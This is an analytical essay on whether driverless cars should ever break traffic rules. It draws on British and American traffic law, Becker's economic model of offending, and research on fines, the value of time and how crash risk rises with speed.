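# Should driverless cars break traffic rules? The factors a rational driver weighs and how they carry over

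## What counts as breaking a traffic rule?

A driverless car, or autonomous vehicle, is a vehicle whose automated system does all the driving, so no human has to stand ready to intervene. These cars mostly fall under the same traffic rules as human drivers, who often break them by speeding, rolling through stop signs and crossing lines they should stay behind. The engineers who build driverless cars, the companies that run them and the governments that license them have to decide whether the cars should ever do the same. One way to approach this question is to look at what a human driver weighs before breaking a rule and ask how much of it still applies when no human is driving.

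In *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance*, Morignot and Nashashibi (2012) describe an ordinary case in which a delivery truck has stopped to unload and blocks the lane. The only way past is across a solid line into the lane for oncoming traffic. A human driver waits for a while, checks that nothing is coming, crosses the line, passes the truck and returns to the lane. Strictly speaking, this breaks the French rules, but Morignot and Nashashibi think nobody would blame the driver after a reasonable wait, and that a police officer on the spot might even order the manoeuvre.

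A human driver decides all this on the street, without having thought about it beforehand, but for a driverless car somebody has to settle it in the design. A car that never crosses a solid line will sit behind the truck until the truck leaves. One that may cross needs criteria for how empty the oncoming lane has to be and how long to wait first, whether engineers write them by hand or a network learns them in training. Morignot and Nashashibi tried to write such a rule. Their program gives the car a "driver emotion" that changes from relaxed to nervous once the wait has run out, but they left the proper length of the wait to cognitive psychology. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) makes the general point that, since no human takes decisions during the drive, the makers must fix the general rules of behaviour when they build the car.

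That overstates things a little, because companies update the software of cars already on the road. Claims Journal's *Teaching Self-Driving Cars Quirky Rules of the Road a Challenge* (2017) assumed that self-driving cars "wouldn't dare" cross a double yellow line, the American counterpart of the solid line. By December 2025 this was no longer true of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) spoke to a passenger whose Waymo had once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. Chris Ludwick, a Waymo product director, told her that the cars now go round a stopped delivery truck as a human would, even across the double line.

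According to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German and European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024), German law requires a driverless car to be able to alert a person, called the "technical supervision", when a manoeuvre needs approval, but that person need not watch the car constantly. The car's design still determines when it sends an alert. German law also requires the car's equipment to be capable of complying with traffic rules on its own, according to the Library of Congress (2021).

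Whether a car breaks a rule by going round the truck depends on where it is. In Great Britain, doing so can be legal. Rule 165 of the Highway Code, the official guide for road users, forbids overtaking across double white lines when the nearer line is solid, but it refers readers to rule 129. *Lines and lane markings on the road* reproduces rule 129, which lets a driver cross the lines if necessary to pass a stationary vehicle, provided the road is clear. If an engineer encoded rule 165 without this exception, the car would wait behind the truck even when the law allowed it to pass.

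American law is less consistent. States generally forbid crossing a solid double yellow line, but the legal guide *When can you cross a double yellow line* notes that the details vary. Washington State lets drivers cross the centre line to avoid an obstruction, but a traffic-law column in the Bainbridge Review found it unclear whether this applies in no-passing zones, since a very literal reading could exclude them. Ludwick's own justification was that the rules conflict, because a driver behind the truck cannot obey both the rule against crossing the double line and the rule against obstructing traffic.

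### Binding rules and advice

Britain's *Highway Code* contains two types of rule, distinguished by their wording. Rules that use "MUST" or "MUST NOT" are legal requirements, and the text cites the law behind each one. Anyone who disobeys them commits a criminal offence and risks a fine, penalty points on the licence, disqualification or, in the most serious cases, prison. Disobeying a rule that uses "should" or "do not" does not in itself lead to prosecution, but courts may use the rule as evidence to establish liability.

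Rules 170 and 171, both in the chapter *Using the road (159 to 203)*, show the difference between advice and a legal requirement. Under Rule 171, where a junction has both a Stop sign and a solid white line, a driver MUST stop before crossing that line, as section 36 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 requires. Rule 170 is advisory. Drivers should take extra care at junctions and, among other things, give way to pedestrians who are crossing, or waiting to cross, a road the driver is turning into.

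So a driver who rolls over the line at a deserted junction has committed an offence, although nobody was in danger. Turning in front of a waiting pedestrian is not an offence under rule 170 alone. Sartor and Wyner use the same pair of rules in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, and note that if the car hits the pedestrian, courts will take the ignored advice into account as a failure in the duty of care. They also find the strict rule easier to put into code. A computer can check whether a car stopped behind a line, but "take extra care" gives it much less to check.

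Binding law is not always that precise, though. In a 2018 consultation on automated vehicles with its counterpart for England and Wales, the Scottish Law Commission points out that road law also contains broad standards, such as the bans on driving dangerously and on driving without due care and attention. These standards can conflict with precise rules, so a driver who obeys every precise rule may still break the law. If a child runs out and braking alone will not prevent a collision, a human driver who obeys the ban on driving on the pavement, rather than swerving onto an apparently empty one, could be guilty of careless or dangerous driving.

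### Exceptions, excuses and penalties

A violation is doing what a traffic rule forbids or failing to do what it requires, whether or not anyone notices. Departing from a "should" rule is not by itself a violation. Neither is an act covered by an exception, where the law permits what the rule otherwise forbids. For example, exceptions allow an ambulance to pass a red light and the British driver to cross the white line on a clear road to get round the truck.

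Sartor and colleagues instead class the ambulance as a "mitigated" violation, because their program checks every vehicle caught by a monitor in the same way, by testing whether the rules allowed that vehicle to do what it did. In their later paper, Sartor and Wyner separate explicit exceptions from mitigating circumstances. This distinction is worth keeping because an engineer can look up an exception in advance and write it into the software.

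A mitigated violation, in the narrower sense, is a detected violation that goes unpunished because the circumstances excuse it. Sartor and colleagues give the example of a driver who is caught speeding but pays no fine after explaining that there was a medical emergency. An officer, prosecutor or judge decides afterwards whether to excuse the violation, so the driver can only guess at the outcome beforehand.

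English judges have been wary of a general defence of necessity, the Scottish Law Commission reports, because they fear it would encourage defendants to claim they had reasonably chosen the lesser evil. Much depends instead on prosecutors, who have considerable discretion not to pursue a minor breach committed for safety's sake. For example, the Road Traffic Act 1988 bans driving on the pavement but makes an exception for saving life, while the Highway Act 1835 bans much the same thing without that exception. A driver who swerves onto the pavement to save a child can therefore rely on the exception under the 1988 Act, but has to rely on the prosecutor's discretion under the 1835 Act.

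A violation is punishable if it is detected and no exception or excuse applies. A driver who ignores a Stop sign in full view of a patrol car, for no particular reason, commits a punishable violation. Sartor and colleagues give the British penalty for failing to comply with a traffic sign as £100 and three points. If no officer or camera is present, the driver commits an undetected violation. One San Francisco resident told Bindley that she makes "California stops", slowing down at the sign without halting, but only when it is safe.

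Sartor and Wyner leave undetected violations out of their model. That is reasonable enough for a study of legal reasoning after the fact, but it leaves out the chance of getting away with it, which matters a great deal to a driver deciding whether to break a rule.

Some violations fit none of these descriptions neatly. British police guidelines, as summarised by the Scottish Law Commission, treat a fixed penalty as appropriate only when a driver exceeds the limit by at least 10% plus 2 miles per hour, or 35 in a 30 zone. A car that passes a speed camera at 33 in that zone is in violation, and the camera can measure it. No circumstance excuses the violation, but the driver normally gets no penalty. To a driver calculating the odds, this is as good as going unseen, because what matters is the chance that somebody both records the violation and penalises it.

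### Why drivers break rules

Some violations avoid harm, as when a driver crosses a solid lane marking to escape a collision or moves past a red light to make room for an emergency vehicle. Others keep traffic moving, such as going round the truck where the law forbids it, or mounting the kerb on a narrow street to get past an oncoming vehicle, which the Scottish Law Commission calls undesirable but sometimes necessary. Drivers also break rules just to save time or money, for example by speeding when they are late or leaving a van in a traffic lane to avoid looking for a space. The truck driver may be the clearest offender in the blocked street if stopping there is illegal.

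We can't tell from the act alone why a driver broke a rule. MTLR's *My Car Broke the Law*, a short law-review post from 2018, describes a car joining a crowded highway where the only safe gap requires going one mile per hour over the limit. The Scottish Law Commission lists other arguments for a little speeding: it can shorten a risky overtaking manoeuvre, it can avoid sharp braking where the limit drops, and some people think, though others disagree, that it helps traffic flow. But a speed camera could record the same speed for someone who is late for work. Motives can also be mixed, as in the case of the blocked lane, where going round the truck frees the cars behind and gets the driver home sooner.

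Motive matters to the driver's decision because it changes how the violation affects the risk of a crash. Swerving to miss a child is meant to reduce the expected harm, whereas speeding to save five minutes usually increases it, and the driver accepts the increase to save the time.

A driverless car has no motive of its own for breaking a rule, so the motive must come from the passenger, the company that runs the car, or the designers who permitted the manoeuvre. Sartor and Wyner give their simulated vehicle a "justification", such as rushing a patient to hospital or merely being in a hurry, and being in a hurry makes it more likely to break rules. They leave open how that goal is chosen, which is an important question for a company with thousands of cars.

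### Four factors and a missing driver

Engineers grade automation on a scale from the standards body SAE International. The law firm Ashurst explains that a level 4 car does all the driving, but only under specific conditions, such as within a defined area. A level 5 car does all the driving without those restrictions. Neither needs a human driver, so both count as driverless.

Sartor and colleagues have such cars in mind when they briefly discuss how a human decides whether a violation is worth it, in a paper mainly about software that encodes British junction rules. They name four factors: the chance of getting caught, the chance of an accident, the effect on journey time and the size of the possible fine. At the blocked lane, a driver would consider whether there is a camera, whether anything is coming the other way, how long the truck will take to unload and how much a ticket would cost.

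The list "mostly applies" to autonomous vehicles too, they write, except that such a car has no driver who could answer, morally or legally, for the decision to break a rule or for its consequences. The short passage offers the factors as examples, without weights or figures, and does not explain what "mostly" excludes. It is also slightly at odds with the earlier point that makers must fix a car's behaviour when they build it. A designer has to weigh the four factors for every blocked lane that a whole fleet will meet, while a human driver weighs them once, for a particular truck on a particular street.

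Others can still be responsible when no driver is, and Sartor and colleagues themselves place most of the liability on manufacturers and programmers. But the law has left a gap in enforcement. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn and, Bindley reports, got an apology through the car's speaker. The law at the time gave them no way to cite a car without a driver.

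The remaining questions are whether each of the four factors could still tip the decision when software does the driving, and whom each one now affects. A human driver who goes round the truck risks the fine, shares the danger with oncoming traffic, and saves time. In a driverless car, the passenger saves time and shares the danger, while the engineer who approved the manoeuvre months earlier is not on the street.

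## How does a rational driver decide whether to break a rule?

The four factors that Sartor and colleagues list are easy to turn into a calculation, because economists have modelled crime in general this way since the 1960s. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974, first published in 1968) assumed that a person commits an offence when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. He thought that offenders had the same basic motives as everyone else but stood to gain or lose different amounts, whereas other theories explained crime by skull types, family upbringing or disenchantment with society. He meant this to cover traffic violations as well as robbery, and he didn't assume that people know all the odds or calculate very quickly.

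"Expected" has its statistical meaning here, an average over many repetitions. If one violation in a hundred leads to a $50 fine, the expected fine is 50 cents. In Becker's formula, a person who gains Y from an offence, and has a probability p of a punishment that costs them f, gets an expected utility of

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U converts money into satisfaction. For a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average outcome, this reduces to the condition that Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, use: offend if the gain exceeds p × f.

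### The rule for a single violation

Traffic adds two things to this. A driver who runs a red light risks a crash as well as a fine, and many drivers feel some discomfort at breaking a rule even when nobody is watching. A risk-neutral driver therefore breaks the rule if

value of time × time saved > detection probability × fine + added crash risk × crash loss + moral cost

The value of time is what a driver would pay to save an hour of travel. The detection probability is the chance that a violation is penalised, so a good excuse lowers it. Multiplying this probability by the fine gives the expected fine.

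The fine also has to include the money value of licence points and driving bans, which is harder to establish. In *Speed Level Regulation on Norwegian Roads*, Jorgensen and Wentzel-Larsen report a 1997 survey in which about 2,000 Norwegian car owners were asked what they would pay to keep their licences. The average was 4,700 kroner (then about £470) to avoid a six-month ban and 8,500 kroner to avoid a twelve-month one.

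Added crash risk is the crash risk of breaking the rule minus the crash risk of obeying it, so it can be negative. Carnis (2019) points out in *Traffic Lights Violations* that braking for a light that has just changed may cause the car behind to run into the back of yours. In that case, crash risk is a reason to go through the light.

The crash loss covers only what the driver expects to bear, such as injury, repairs and lost time. Harm to a pedestrian counts only if the driver has to pay for it or minds causing it. If the driver minds, the harm counts as part of the moral cost, which is the driver's discomfort at breaking the rule, expressed in money.

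Carnis applies nearly the same decision rule to red lights but leaves out the moral burden of breaking the law. Stopping always loses the driver a little time. Running the light loses nothing if the junction is clear and unwatched, but it brings a larger loss if a camera or police officer is there and a much larger one if another car is crossing. The best choice therefore depends on what the driver believes about the junction.

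The decision also depends on what other drivers do. Carnis describes two drivers who meet at a junction without lights. If both stop, both lose time, and if both go, they crash. Each does best by going while the other stops. A traffic light sets whose turn it is, and a driver who runs it relies on the others to obey it.

### A red light, term by term

Suppose a driver who is running late values time at $60 an hour and would wait one minute at a red light. Running the light gains $1.00. *The Response to Large and Small Penalties in a Natural Experiment* (Bar-Ilan, 2000) provides some real figures for the other side of the inequality. In Fairfax, Virginia, the fine was $50, and police ticketed about 1.1% of red-light violations before the city installed cameras, so the expected fine was 55 cents. In San Francisco, about 0.02% of violations led to a crash with injuries. If such a crash costs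 the driver $10,000, the expected crash loss is $2.00. Adding 20 cents of moral cost brings the total to $2.75, which is more than the $1.00 gain, so the driver stops.

This example is only illustrative, because the value of time, the crash loss and the moral cost are invented and the other numbers come from two different cities. The table changes one term at a time, except in the last row, which adds a camera to the empty junction. Bar-Ilan estimates that 3.6% of violations in Fairfax were ticketed after the cameras were installed.

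| Situation | Time gained | Expected fine | Crash loss | Moral cost | Total cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $1.00 | $0.55 | $2.00 | $0.20 | $2.75 | Stop |
| No enforcement | $1.00 | $0 | $2.00 | $0.20 | $2.20 | Stop |
| No moral cost | $1.00 | $0.55 | $2.00 | $0 | $2.55 | Stop |
| Three-minute wait | $3.00 | $0.55 | $2.00 | $0.20 | $2.75 | Go |
| Empty junction, a tenth of the crash risk | $1.00 | $0.55 | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.95 | Go |
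| Empty junction with a camera | $1.00 | $1.80 | $0.20 | $0.20 | $2.20 | Stop |

At the ordinary junction, enforcement doesn't affect the decision, because the fear of a crash is enough to stop the driver. The crash risk would have to fall from 1 in 5,000 to below 1 in 40,000 before the driver would be better off going. At the empty junction, the decision depends on whether there is a camera. So the fine matters most where the violation is least dangerous, which is also where drivers are most likely to resent being fined.

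A longer wait can also change the decision. Carnis cites guidelines that recommend keeping red phases under two minutes, since drivers stop respecting a light that takes too long. In the example, avoiding a two-minute wait would gain the driver only $2.00, which is not quite enough to justify running the light. With a one-minute wait, the driver would run the light only if they valued their time at more than $165 an hour, which is implausible for a commuter but plausible for someone taking a badly injured passenger to hospital.

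The crash term is the largest and also the least certain. Bar-Ilan's figure for Fairfax is 0.2%, ten times the San Francisco one, because it includes crashes that only damaged property. The risk also varies a lot around these averages. According to Carnis, one field study found that 90% of violations took place in the first two seconds of red, when every light at the junction was red. A driver who goes through then runs a much smaller risk than one who goes through twenty seconds later, and also saves more time.

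A driver has only a few seconds to decide at a changing light, so some violations are mistakes. Carnis notes that the economic model usually leaves this out, because it assumes people see the situation clearly and have time to choose. The model fits better when the driver has been sitting at the light for a while, or is choosing a speed for a long motorway trip.

### Choosing a speed

A driver either runs a red light or stops at it, but speeding is a matter of degree. The driver has to choose how fast to go, and Jorgensen and Wentzel-Larsen treat this as finding the speed with the lowest total cost per kilometre:

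TC = T(s) + Q(s) + q × F(x) + M(x)

Here s is the speed and x is the amount by which it exceeds the limit. T is the cost of the time the kilometre takes, and Q is the accident loss that the driver expects to bear. The perceived chance of detection per kilometre is q, which rises with the level of policing, and F is the perceived penalty. M is the moral cost. F and M are both zero at or below the limit. (In the original, F and M also depend on the limit itself.)

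If the speed that minimizes a driver's total cost is above the limit, it satisfies the first-order condition that the time saved by going slightly faster is worth exactly as much as the added accident loss, expected penalty and moral cost. The driver should speed up if the time is worth more than that and slow down if it is worth less.

Even on a road without a speed limit, a rational driver would stop accelerating at some point, because each extra km/h saves less time than the last. Going from 50 to 60 km/h saves 12 seconds per kilometre, but going from 110 to 120 saves less than three. Jorgensen and Wentzel-Larsen also assume that each extra km/h adds more to the expected accident loss than the last one did.

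For cautious drivers, that point lies below the limit. Neither fines nor conscience affects their speed, so stricter enforcement would not change it. Among the others, the driver who would go fastest without a limit may not be the one who breaks it by the most. Jorgensen and Wentzel-Larsen compare a driver who has little fear of crashing with one who is more afraid but also in more of a hurry. Without a limit, the less fearful driver goes faster. But if penalties and conscience keep both at moderate speeds, where the fear of a crash matters less, the hurried driver can be the faster of the two.

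The model also implies that lowering a speed limit by 10 km/h slows these drivers by less than 10 km/h, provided the penalty for exceeding the limit by a given amount stays the same.

All of this depends on what drivers believe. People who overrate their own skill expect a smaller accident loss and therefore drive faster. Jorgensen and Wentzel-Larsen suggest that they probably also feel less guilty about it, because they think they are putting others at less risk. A heavier penalty may also increase the moral cost by showing how seriously society takes the offence. The terms are therefore not independent, and a higher fine may slow drivers more than the change in the expected fine alone would.

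### Why stepped fines favour certain speeds

In many countries, the penalty rises in steps rather than smoothly with speed, as the first-order condition assumes. Traxler, Westermaier and Wohlschlegel (2017), in *Bunching on the Autobahn?*, set out the German penalty scale of February 2009 for roads outside built-up areas. A driver paid €30 for going 16 to 20 km/h over the limit, but €93.50 for going 21 to 25 km/h over, and also received a penalty point.

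Between two steps, going faster doesn't increase the penalty. A driver who is already 16 km/h over the limit can go to 20 over without risking a larger fine, so only the accident loss and the moral cost deter them. At 21 over, the expected penalty jumps. Many drivers who would otherwise choose 22 or 23 over should therefore settle at 20, just below the step.

Whether drivers slow down to avoid a jump in the penalty depends on the size of the jump multiplied by the probability of detection. Suppose a driver wants to go 24 km/h over a limit of 100 on a 10-kilometre stretch and values time at €20 an hour. Slowing to 120 km/h adds just under ten seconds, worth about five cents. The net loss is even smaller, because driving more slowly also saves some fuel and reduces the crash risk. If the chance of detection on the stretch is 1 in 1,000, a jump of €63.50 has an expected cost of more than six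 cents, so slowing down is worthwhile. If detection is rare enough, the driver does better to stay at 124 km/h.

Jorgensen and Wentzel-Larsen, who also studied stepped fines, in Norway, argue that if drivers all know the steps, they will tend to choose similar speeds, which makes accidents less likely. They recommend leaving the steps where they are so that more people learn them. But stepped fines give drivers no reason to slow down between steps, although every extra km/h adds to the danger. Real drivers only partly follow the prediction. Traxler and colleagues found modest clustering at some German steps, while Kaila (2026), in *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?*, found no clustering below a much larger jump in Finland.

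### When does speeding pay?

Danish fines, by contrast, rose in proportion to the excess speed, which makes it possible to work out how much detection would keep a driver at the limit. Fosgerau (2005), in *Speed and Income*, starts with a person who divides their time between work and travel, so that an hour on the road costs an hour's wage. If we leave out fuel and assume risk neutrality, the cost of driving one kilometre is

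w/V + p × F × (V − S)

where V is the chosen speed, S is the speed limit, w is the hourly value of time, p is the detection probability per kilometre and F is the fine for each km/h over the limit. The first part is the cost of the time, since a kilometre at speed V takes 1/V hours, and the second is the expected fine.

Now suppose the driver is exactly at the limit and considers going 1 km/h faster. The time saved is worth about w/S², and the expected fine goes up by p × F. Speeding pays if the first amount is larger, in other words if

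p < w/(S²F)

Fosgerau uses figures for Danish motorways at the time, when the limit was 110 km/h and the fine was 54 kroner per km/h over it. He values time at 72 kroner an hour, the average wage in his sample after 50% tax. (He calls this the pre-tax wage, but his calculation deducts the tax.) He gives the resulting threshold as 1 in 7,600 per kilometre, which looks like a slip, since 72 / (110² × 54) is about 1 in 9,100.

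Actual detection was far below either figure, so the difference hardly matters. Danish police recorded about 9,000 speeding cases a year on motorways, where people drove 4,780 million kilometres, or roughly one case per 500,000 kilometres. Going 1 km/h faster saved the average driver about 0.6 øre (0.006 kroner) per kilometre and added about 0.01 øre to the expected fine. Detection would have had to be almost 60 times as frequent for the expected fine to cancel out that saving.

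However, the recorded rate is based on all kilometres driven, including those within the limit, so the chance of detection per kilometre of speeding must have been higher. If half of the kilometres were driven above the limit, that chance would be double the recorded rate, or about 1 in 270,000. The conclusion would change only if less than 2% of the kilometres were driven above the limit, and the average passenger car was doing 119 km/h. Fosgerau also notes that the 9,000 cases included most, but not quite all, of the violations recorded on motorways.

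A more serious limitation is that this version leaves out the risk of a crash. The formula gives a best speed of about 840 km/h, so something other than the fine must have kept Danish drivers near 119 km/h. Fosgerau mentions fuel, accident risk, and the noise and vibration of driving fast, and conscience presumably plays a part too. The calculation therefore shows that the expected fine was too small to keep a driver at the limit, but not that speeding was worthwhile overall.

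The threshold also depends strongly on the speed limit, because S is squared. Each extra km/h saves more time at low speeds, so with the same wage and fine, a 50 km/h road would need a detection rate of about 1 in 1,900 per kilometre, nearly five times the motorway figure. The threshold is proportional to w, so deterring a driver who earns twice the average wage takes twice the detection rate or twice the fine.

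### Can a high fine replace frequent detection?

If detection was almost 60 times too rare, Denmark could in theory have made the fine 60 times larger instead of hiring more police. Becker's essay is known for this argument. Risk-neutral offenders care only about the product of probability and punishment, so halving the probability and doubling the punishment leaves their behaviour unchanged. But it costs society less, because catching people takes police, judges and juries, whereas a fine only moves money from the offender to everyone else. The cheapest policy is therefore to catch very few people and fine them enormously. Bar-Ilan quotes "hang tax evaders with probability zero", the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm's version of the argument for tax.

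By Fosgerau's figures, the Danish fine would have had to be about 3,200 kroner for each km/h over the limit. A driver recorded at 120 km/h in a 110 km/h zone would have owed nearly 32,000 kroner, about three months' take-home pay for the average driver in his sample, instead of 540 kroner.

Many drivers could not pay a fine that large, which is the first limit on the argument. Polinsky and Shavell cap the fine at the offender's wealth, since the state cannot take more than a person has. A driver with 10,000 kroner loses no more from a fine of 32,000 than from one of 10,000. To deter that driver, the police would have to catch offenders about three times as often, or the state would have to use another punishment. Becker accepts that people who can't pay need other punishments, though he prefers letting them pay in instalments where possible. He cites a study in which about half of those convicted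 of minor crimes could not pay their fines.

Actual fines may be well below this ceiling. Jorgensen and Wentzel-Larsen concluded that Norway's fines could have been higher, because the agency that collected them reported few problems doing so even after an increase of about 25% in 1997. But a fine that most people can pay may still be a heavy burden for the poorest. In Finland, fines depend on income once a driver is more than 20 km/h over the limit. Kaila estimates that a fixed fine at that point, if it deterred repeat offences equally well, would take about 40% of a month's net income from drivers in the poorest quarter, compared with 25% under the current system.

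Economists disagree about whether fines should depend on income. In Fosgerau's model, a fine proportional to income would cancel out the higher value that richer people put on their time, so everyone would drive at the same speed, apart from differences due to fuel costs. Becker argues that a fine should reflect the harm done, not the offender's income. He mentions a cartoon in which a police car carries a sign charging $5 for every mile per hour over the limit and inviting drivers to "pick out speed you can afford".

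The disagreement is about what a fine is for. A rich driver who speeds and pays the fine has done nothing inefficient if the fine is a price for the danger caused, but the fine has failed if it is meant to make people obey the limit.

Another limit is that people are not always risk-neutral. A rare, large fine deters risk-averse drivers particularly well, because they dislike a small chance of a ruinous fine more than its average cost would suggest. But Polinsky and Shavell point out that the risk also burdens those who still offend, so a smaller fine with more frequent detection can be better policy. A rare, large fine is a poor deterrent for people who enjoy risk. Becker thought many offenders did enjoy risk, because judges and others with experience of the courts generally believed that the certainty of punishment mattered more than its severity.

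Bar-Ilan treats a crash at a red light as a natural example of a huge but improbable penalty. Suppose running the light saves one minute and carries a 0.2% chance of a crash equivalent to losing 24 hours. The expected loss is almost three minutes, so a risk-neutral driver stops. But in Bar-Ilan's model, even a slight taste for risk makes a driver go. Adding a 4% chance of a 24-minute penalty raises the expected loss by only about one minute, yet a driver would then need a taste for risk roughly six times as strong to go. No fine is large enough to deter drivers with a taste for risk if detection is rare enough.

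Bar-Ilan concludes that people who run red lights behave as risk-lovers. But a driver who doesn't enjoy risk would behave in much the same way if they treated a 1 in 500 chance as zero, or if they ran the light only in the first second of red, when the danger is far below average. The distinction may not matter much for enforcement, since smaller, more frequent fines should work better than rare, huge ones on both risk-lovers and people who ignore small chances.

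Finally, penalties must be proportionate to the offence and to each other. Jorgensen and Wentzel-Larsen say speeding fines must be reasonable compared with fines for other offences. If driving 10 km/h over the limit already cost a driver everything they owned, a larger fine could not deter them from going 50 over. Heavy fines would also make punishment depend largely on luck. At the recorded Danish rate, a person who drove 15,000 kilometres a year on motorways would be caught about once in 35 years, so nearly everyone who sped would pay nothing while a few lost months of income. Becker recognised that society might consider such unequal treatment a harm in itself.

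He also saw that very severe punishments can make judges and juries unwilling to convict. If courts acquit more drivers, the detection probability falls, so raising the fine beyond a certain point could lower the expected fine.

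## How large are the costs and gains on real roads?

The time gained by speeding up, which shrinks as speed rises, is easy to calculate. Over a distance D, going from speed v to speed v + d saves

D × d / (v × (v + d))

and the bottom of this fraction grows roughly with the square of the speed. The table shows what an extra 10 km/h is worth over 10 km.

| Speeds compared | Time at lower speed | Time at higher speed | Time saved |
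|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 40 km/h | 20 min | 15 min | 5 min |
| 50 and 60 km/h | 12 min | 10 min | 2 min |
| 70 and 80 km/h | 8 min 34 s | 7 min 30 s | 1 min 4 s |
| 90 and 100 km/h | 6 min 40 s | 6 min | 40 s |
| 110 and 120 km/h | 5 min 27 s | 5 min | 27 s |

Speeding saves less time on real roads than it would at a steady speed, because lights, bends and other cars keep drivers from holding one speed for long. Ellison and Greaves (2015), in *Speeding in urban environments*, recorded how 106 people in Sydney drove over five weeks and found that speeding saved the average driver 26 seconds a day. The NSW Government (2022) tells drivers that going 5 km/h over a 60 km/h limit saves 75 seconds on an average commute. Even that figure looks high, since saving 75 seconds would take about 16 km of driving at a steady 65 km/h.

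### What drivers think they save

Drivers are bad at estimating how much time they save by driving faster. Rowland and McLeod (2017), in *Travel time savings and speed*, asked 850 New Zealand drivers about two trips that normally take half an hour. On the first, driving at 60 km/h instead of 50 saves five minutes, and 72% of respondents guessed too low. On the second, driving at 110 km/h instead of 95 saves 4.1 minutes, and about 60% guessed too high. The exact percentages may be unreliable, because both correct answers fell at the edge of a multiple-choice range, so a small error could put someone in the wrong range.

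Psychologists call this pattern the time-saving bias. People assume that the time saved is closer to proportional to the increase in speed than it is, so they underestimate the time saved by speeding up in town and overestimate it on the motorway. Rowland and McLeod cite a 2009 survey by Fuller and colleagues in which drivers guessed, on average, that covering a given distance at 70 mph instead of 60 would save 346 seconds. It would actually save 86.

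Teaching people about the bias may not correct it. After reading material on the drawbacks and benefits of speeding, the New Zealand drivers gave lower estimates of the time saved, but not more accurate ones. Saving time is also only one motive for speeding, as 32% agreed that they sped to arrive sooner and 48% disagreed.

A driver who overestimates the gain from speeding drives faster than they would if they judged it correctly, and so uses more fuel and has a higher risk of crashing. Tscharaktschiew (2016), in *The private (unnoticed) welfare cost of highway speeding behavior*, estimates this loss for German motorways at no more than 1.2 euro cents per kilometre, or about €500 to €1,500 over a driving lifetime. The loss disappears once he also counts the benefit of the extra fuel tax these drivers pay.

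### What is an hour worth?

We need to put a price on the time saved to compare it with the other terms. Researchers can survey people about what they would pay, but Wolff (2014), in *Value of time*, inferred the value from how fast people drove when petrol prices changed. Above about 60 mph, a car burns more fuel per mile the faster it goes, so a driver who slows down gives up time to save petrol. We can therefore work out what drivers think their time is worth from how much they slow down when petrol gets more expensive.

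Wolff found that each extra dollar per gallon of petrol slowed weekday late-afternoon traffic by 0.27 mph, after controlling for weather, season, time of day and local incomes. He used hourly speed records from eight sites in rural Washington State from 2005 to 2008, when petrol cost between $1.83 and $4.41 a gallon. He chose flat, straight stretches with a 70 mph limit and little traffic, where drivers could pick their own speed.

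Suppose petrol rises from $3 to $4 and a driver slows from 70.82 to 70.55 mph. A one-hour trip now takes about 14 seconds longer and uses 4.6 cents less petrol. The average car carried 1.2 people, so the occupants lose about 16.5 seconds between them, which values an hour of one person's time at $10.02.

This is a lower bound, because slowing down also reduces the risk of a crash or a ticket. Wolff adds $1.50 for the crash risk and $1.17 for the ticket risk, which gives an upper bound of about $12.70. The range is 45% to 63% of the average wage before tax.

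Other methods give quite different estimates of the value of time. Wolff cites estimates of 93% of the wage from a study of Los Angeles toll lanes and 14% to 27% from a survey. He suspects the toll-lane figure is too high because people also pay to avoid the frustration of a traffic jam.

His own method assumes that drivers do this calculation at the wheel, but he doubts that they do. He thinks it more likely that high fuel prices remind them that driving faster uses more fuel. The time-saving bias is also a problem, because if drivers believed they were giving up a minute rather than 14 seconds, they valued an hour at much less than $10.

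### How much more dangerous is a faster car?

The Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson proposed the best-known formula in 1981. His power model relates the number of crashes on a road to the average speed of its traffic:

crashes after = crashes before × (new speed / old speed)^k

Nilsson's values for the exponent k are 4 for fatal crashes, 3 for crashes that kill or seriously injure someone, and 2 for all crashes with injuries (Cameron and Elvik 2010, *Nilsson's Power Model connecting speed and road trauma*). Elvik (2009), in *The Power Model of the relationship between speed and road safety*, checked the model against 526 estimates from 115 studies and found that it described the data well, with different versions for urban and rural roads.

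Newer data point to a steeper relation. Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019), in *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, looked only at studies published after 2000 in which a new speed limit or a change in enforcement had altered traffic speeds. Their best exponents are 5.5 for deaths and 3.9 for injury crashes. They also fitted an exponential model, in which the effect depends on the number of km/h added and not on the percentage:

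crashes after = crashes before × e^(b × (new speed − old speed))

Here b is 0.08 for deaths and 0.06 for injury crashes, with speeds in km/h.

If the average speed on a road rises from 80 to 90 km/h, each driver saves 50 seconds over 10 km. The power model predicts 60% more fatal crashes with Nilsson's original exponent and 91% more deaths with the newer one. The exponential model predicts 123% more deaths. Under that model, every extra 10 km/h multiplies deaths by 2.2 whatever the starting speed, but saves less time as the starting speed rises.

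Both models fit the data well, but the data include only 18 estimates for deaths and 31 for injury crashes. Studies from the fastest roads implied that slowing traffic from 125 to 95 km/h would almost eliminate deaths, which Elvik and colleagues considered implausible. Their recommended values therefore leave out starting speeds above 95 km/h. At motorway speeds, the two models give very different results. Going from 70 to 80 mph (113 to 129 km/h) multiplies deaths by 2.1 in the power model and by 3.6 in the exponential one.

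An individual driver also needs to know how risk changes when one car speeds and the rest don't, which studies of average traffic speed don't quite measure. Elvik and colleagues reanalysed three Australian studies that compared cars in crashes with other cars on the same roads, and found that risk rose with a single car's speed in much the same way as with average speed, though perhaps slightly less steeply. But these studies didn't control for who was driving. People who drive fast may take other risks as well, in which case some of the danger attributed to speed comes from those other risks.

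Elvik (2019), in *A comprehensive and unified framework for analysing the effects on injuries*, applies the exponential model to individual drivers on Norwegian roads with an 80 km/h limit. A driver at 96 km/h has 4.9 times the death rate and 2.2 times the slight injury rate of a driver at the average speed of 76 km/h.

The NSW Government gives an even higher figure, saying that driving 5 km/h over a 60 km/h limit doubles the risk of a crash. The exponential model predicts 35% more injury crashes. Either is a large increase in risk to accept to save 75 seconds.

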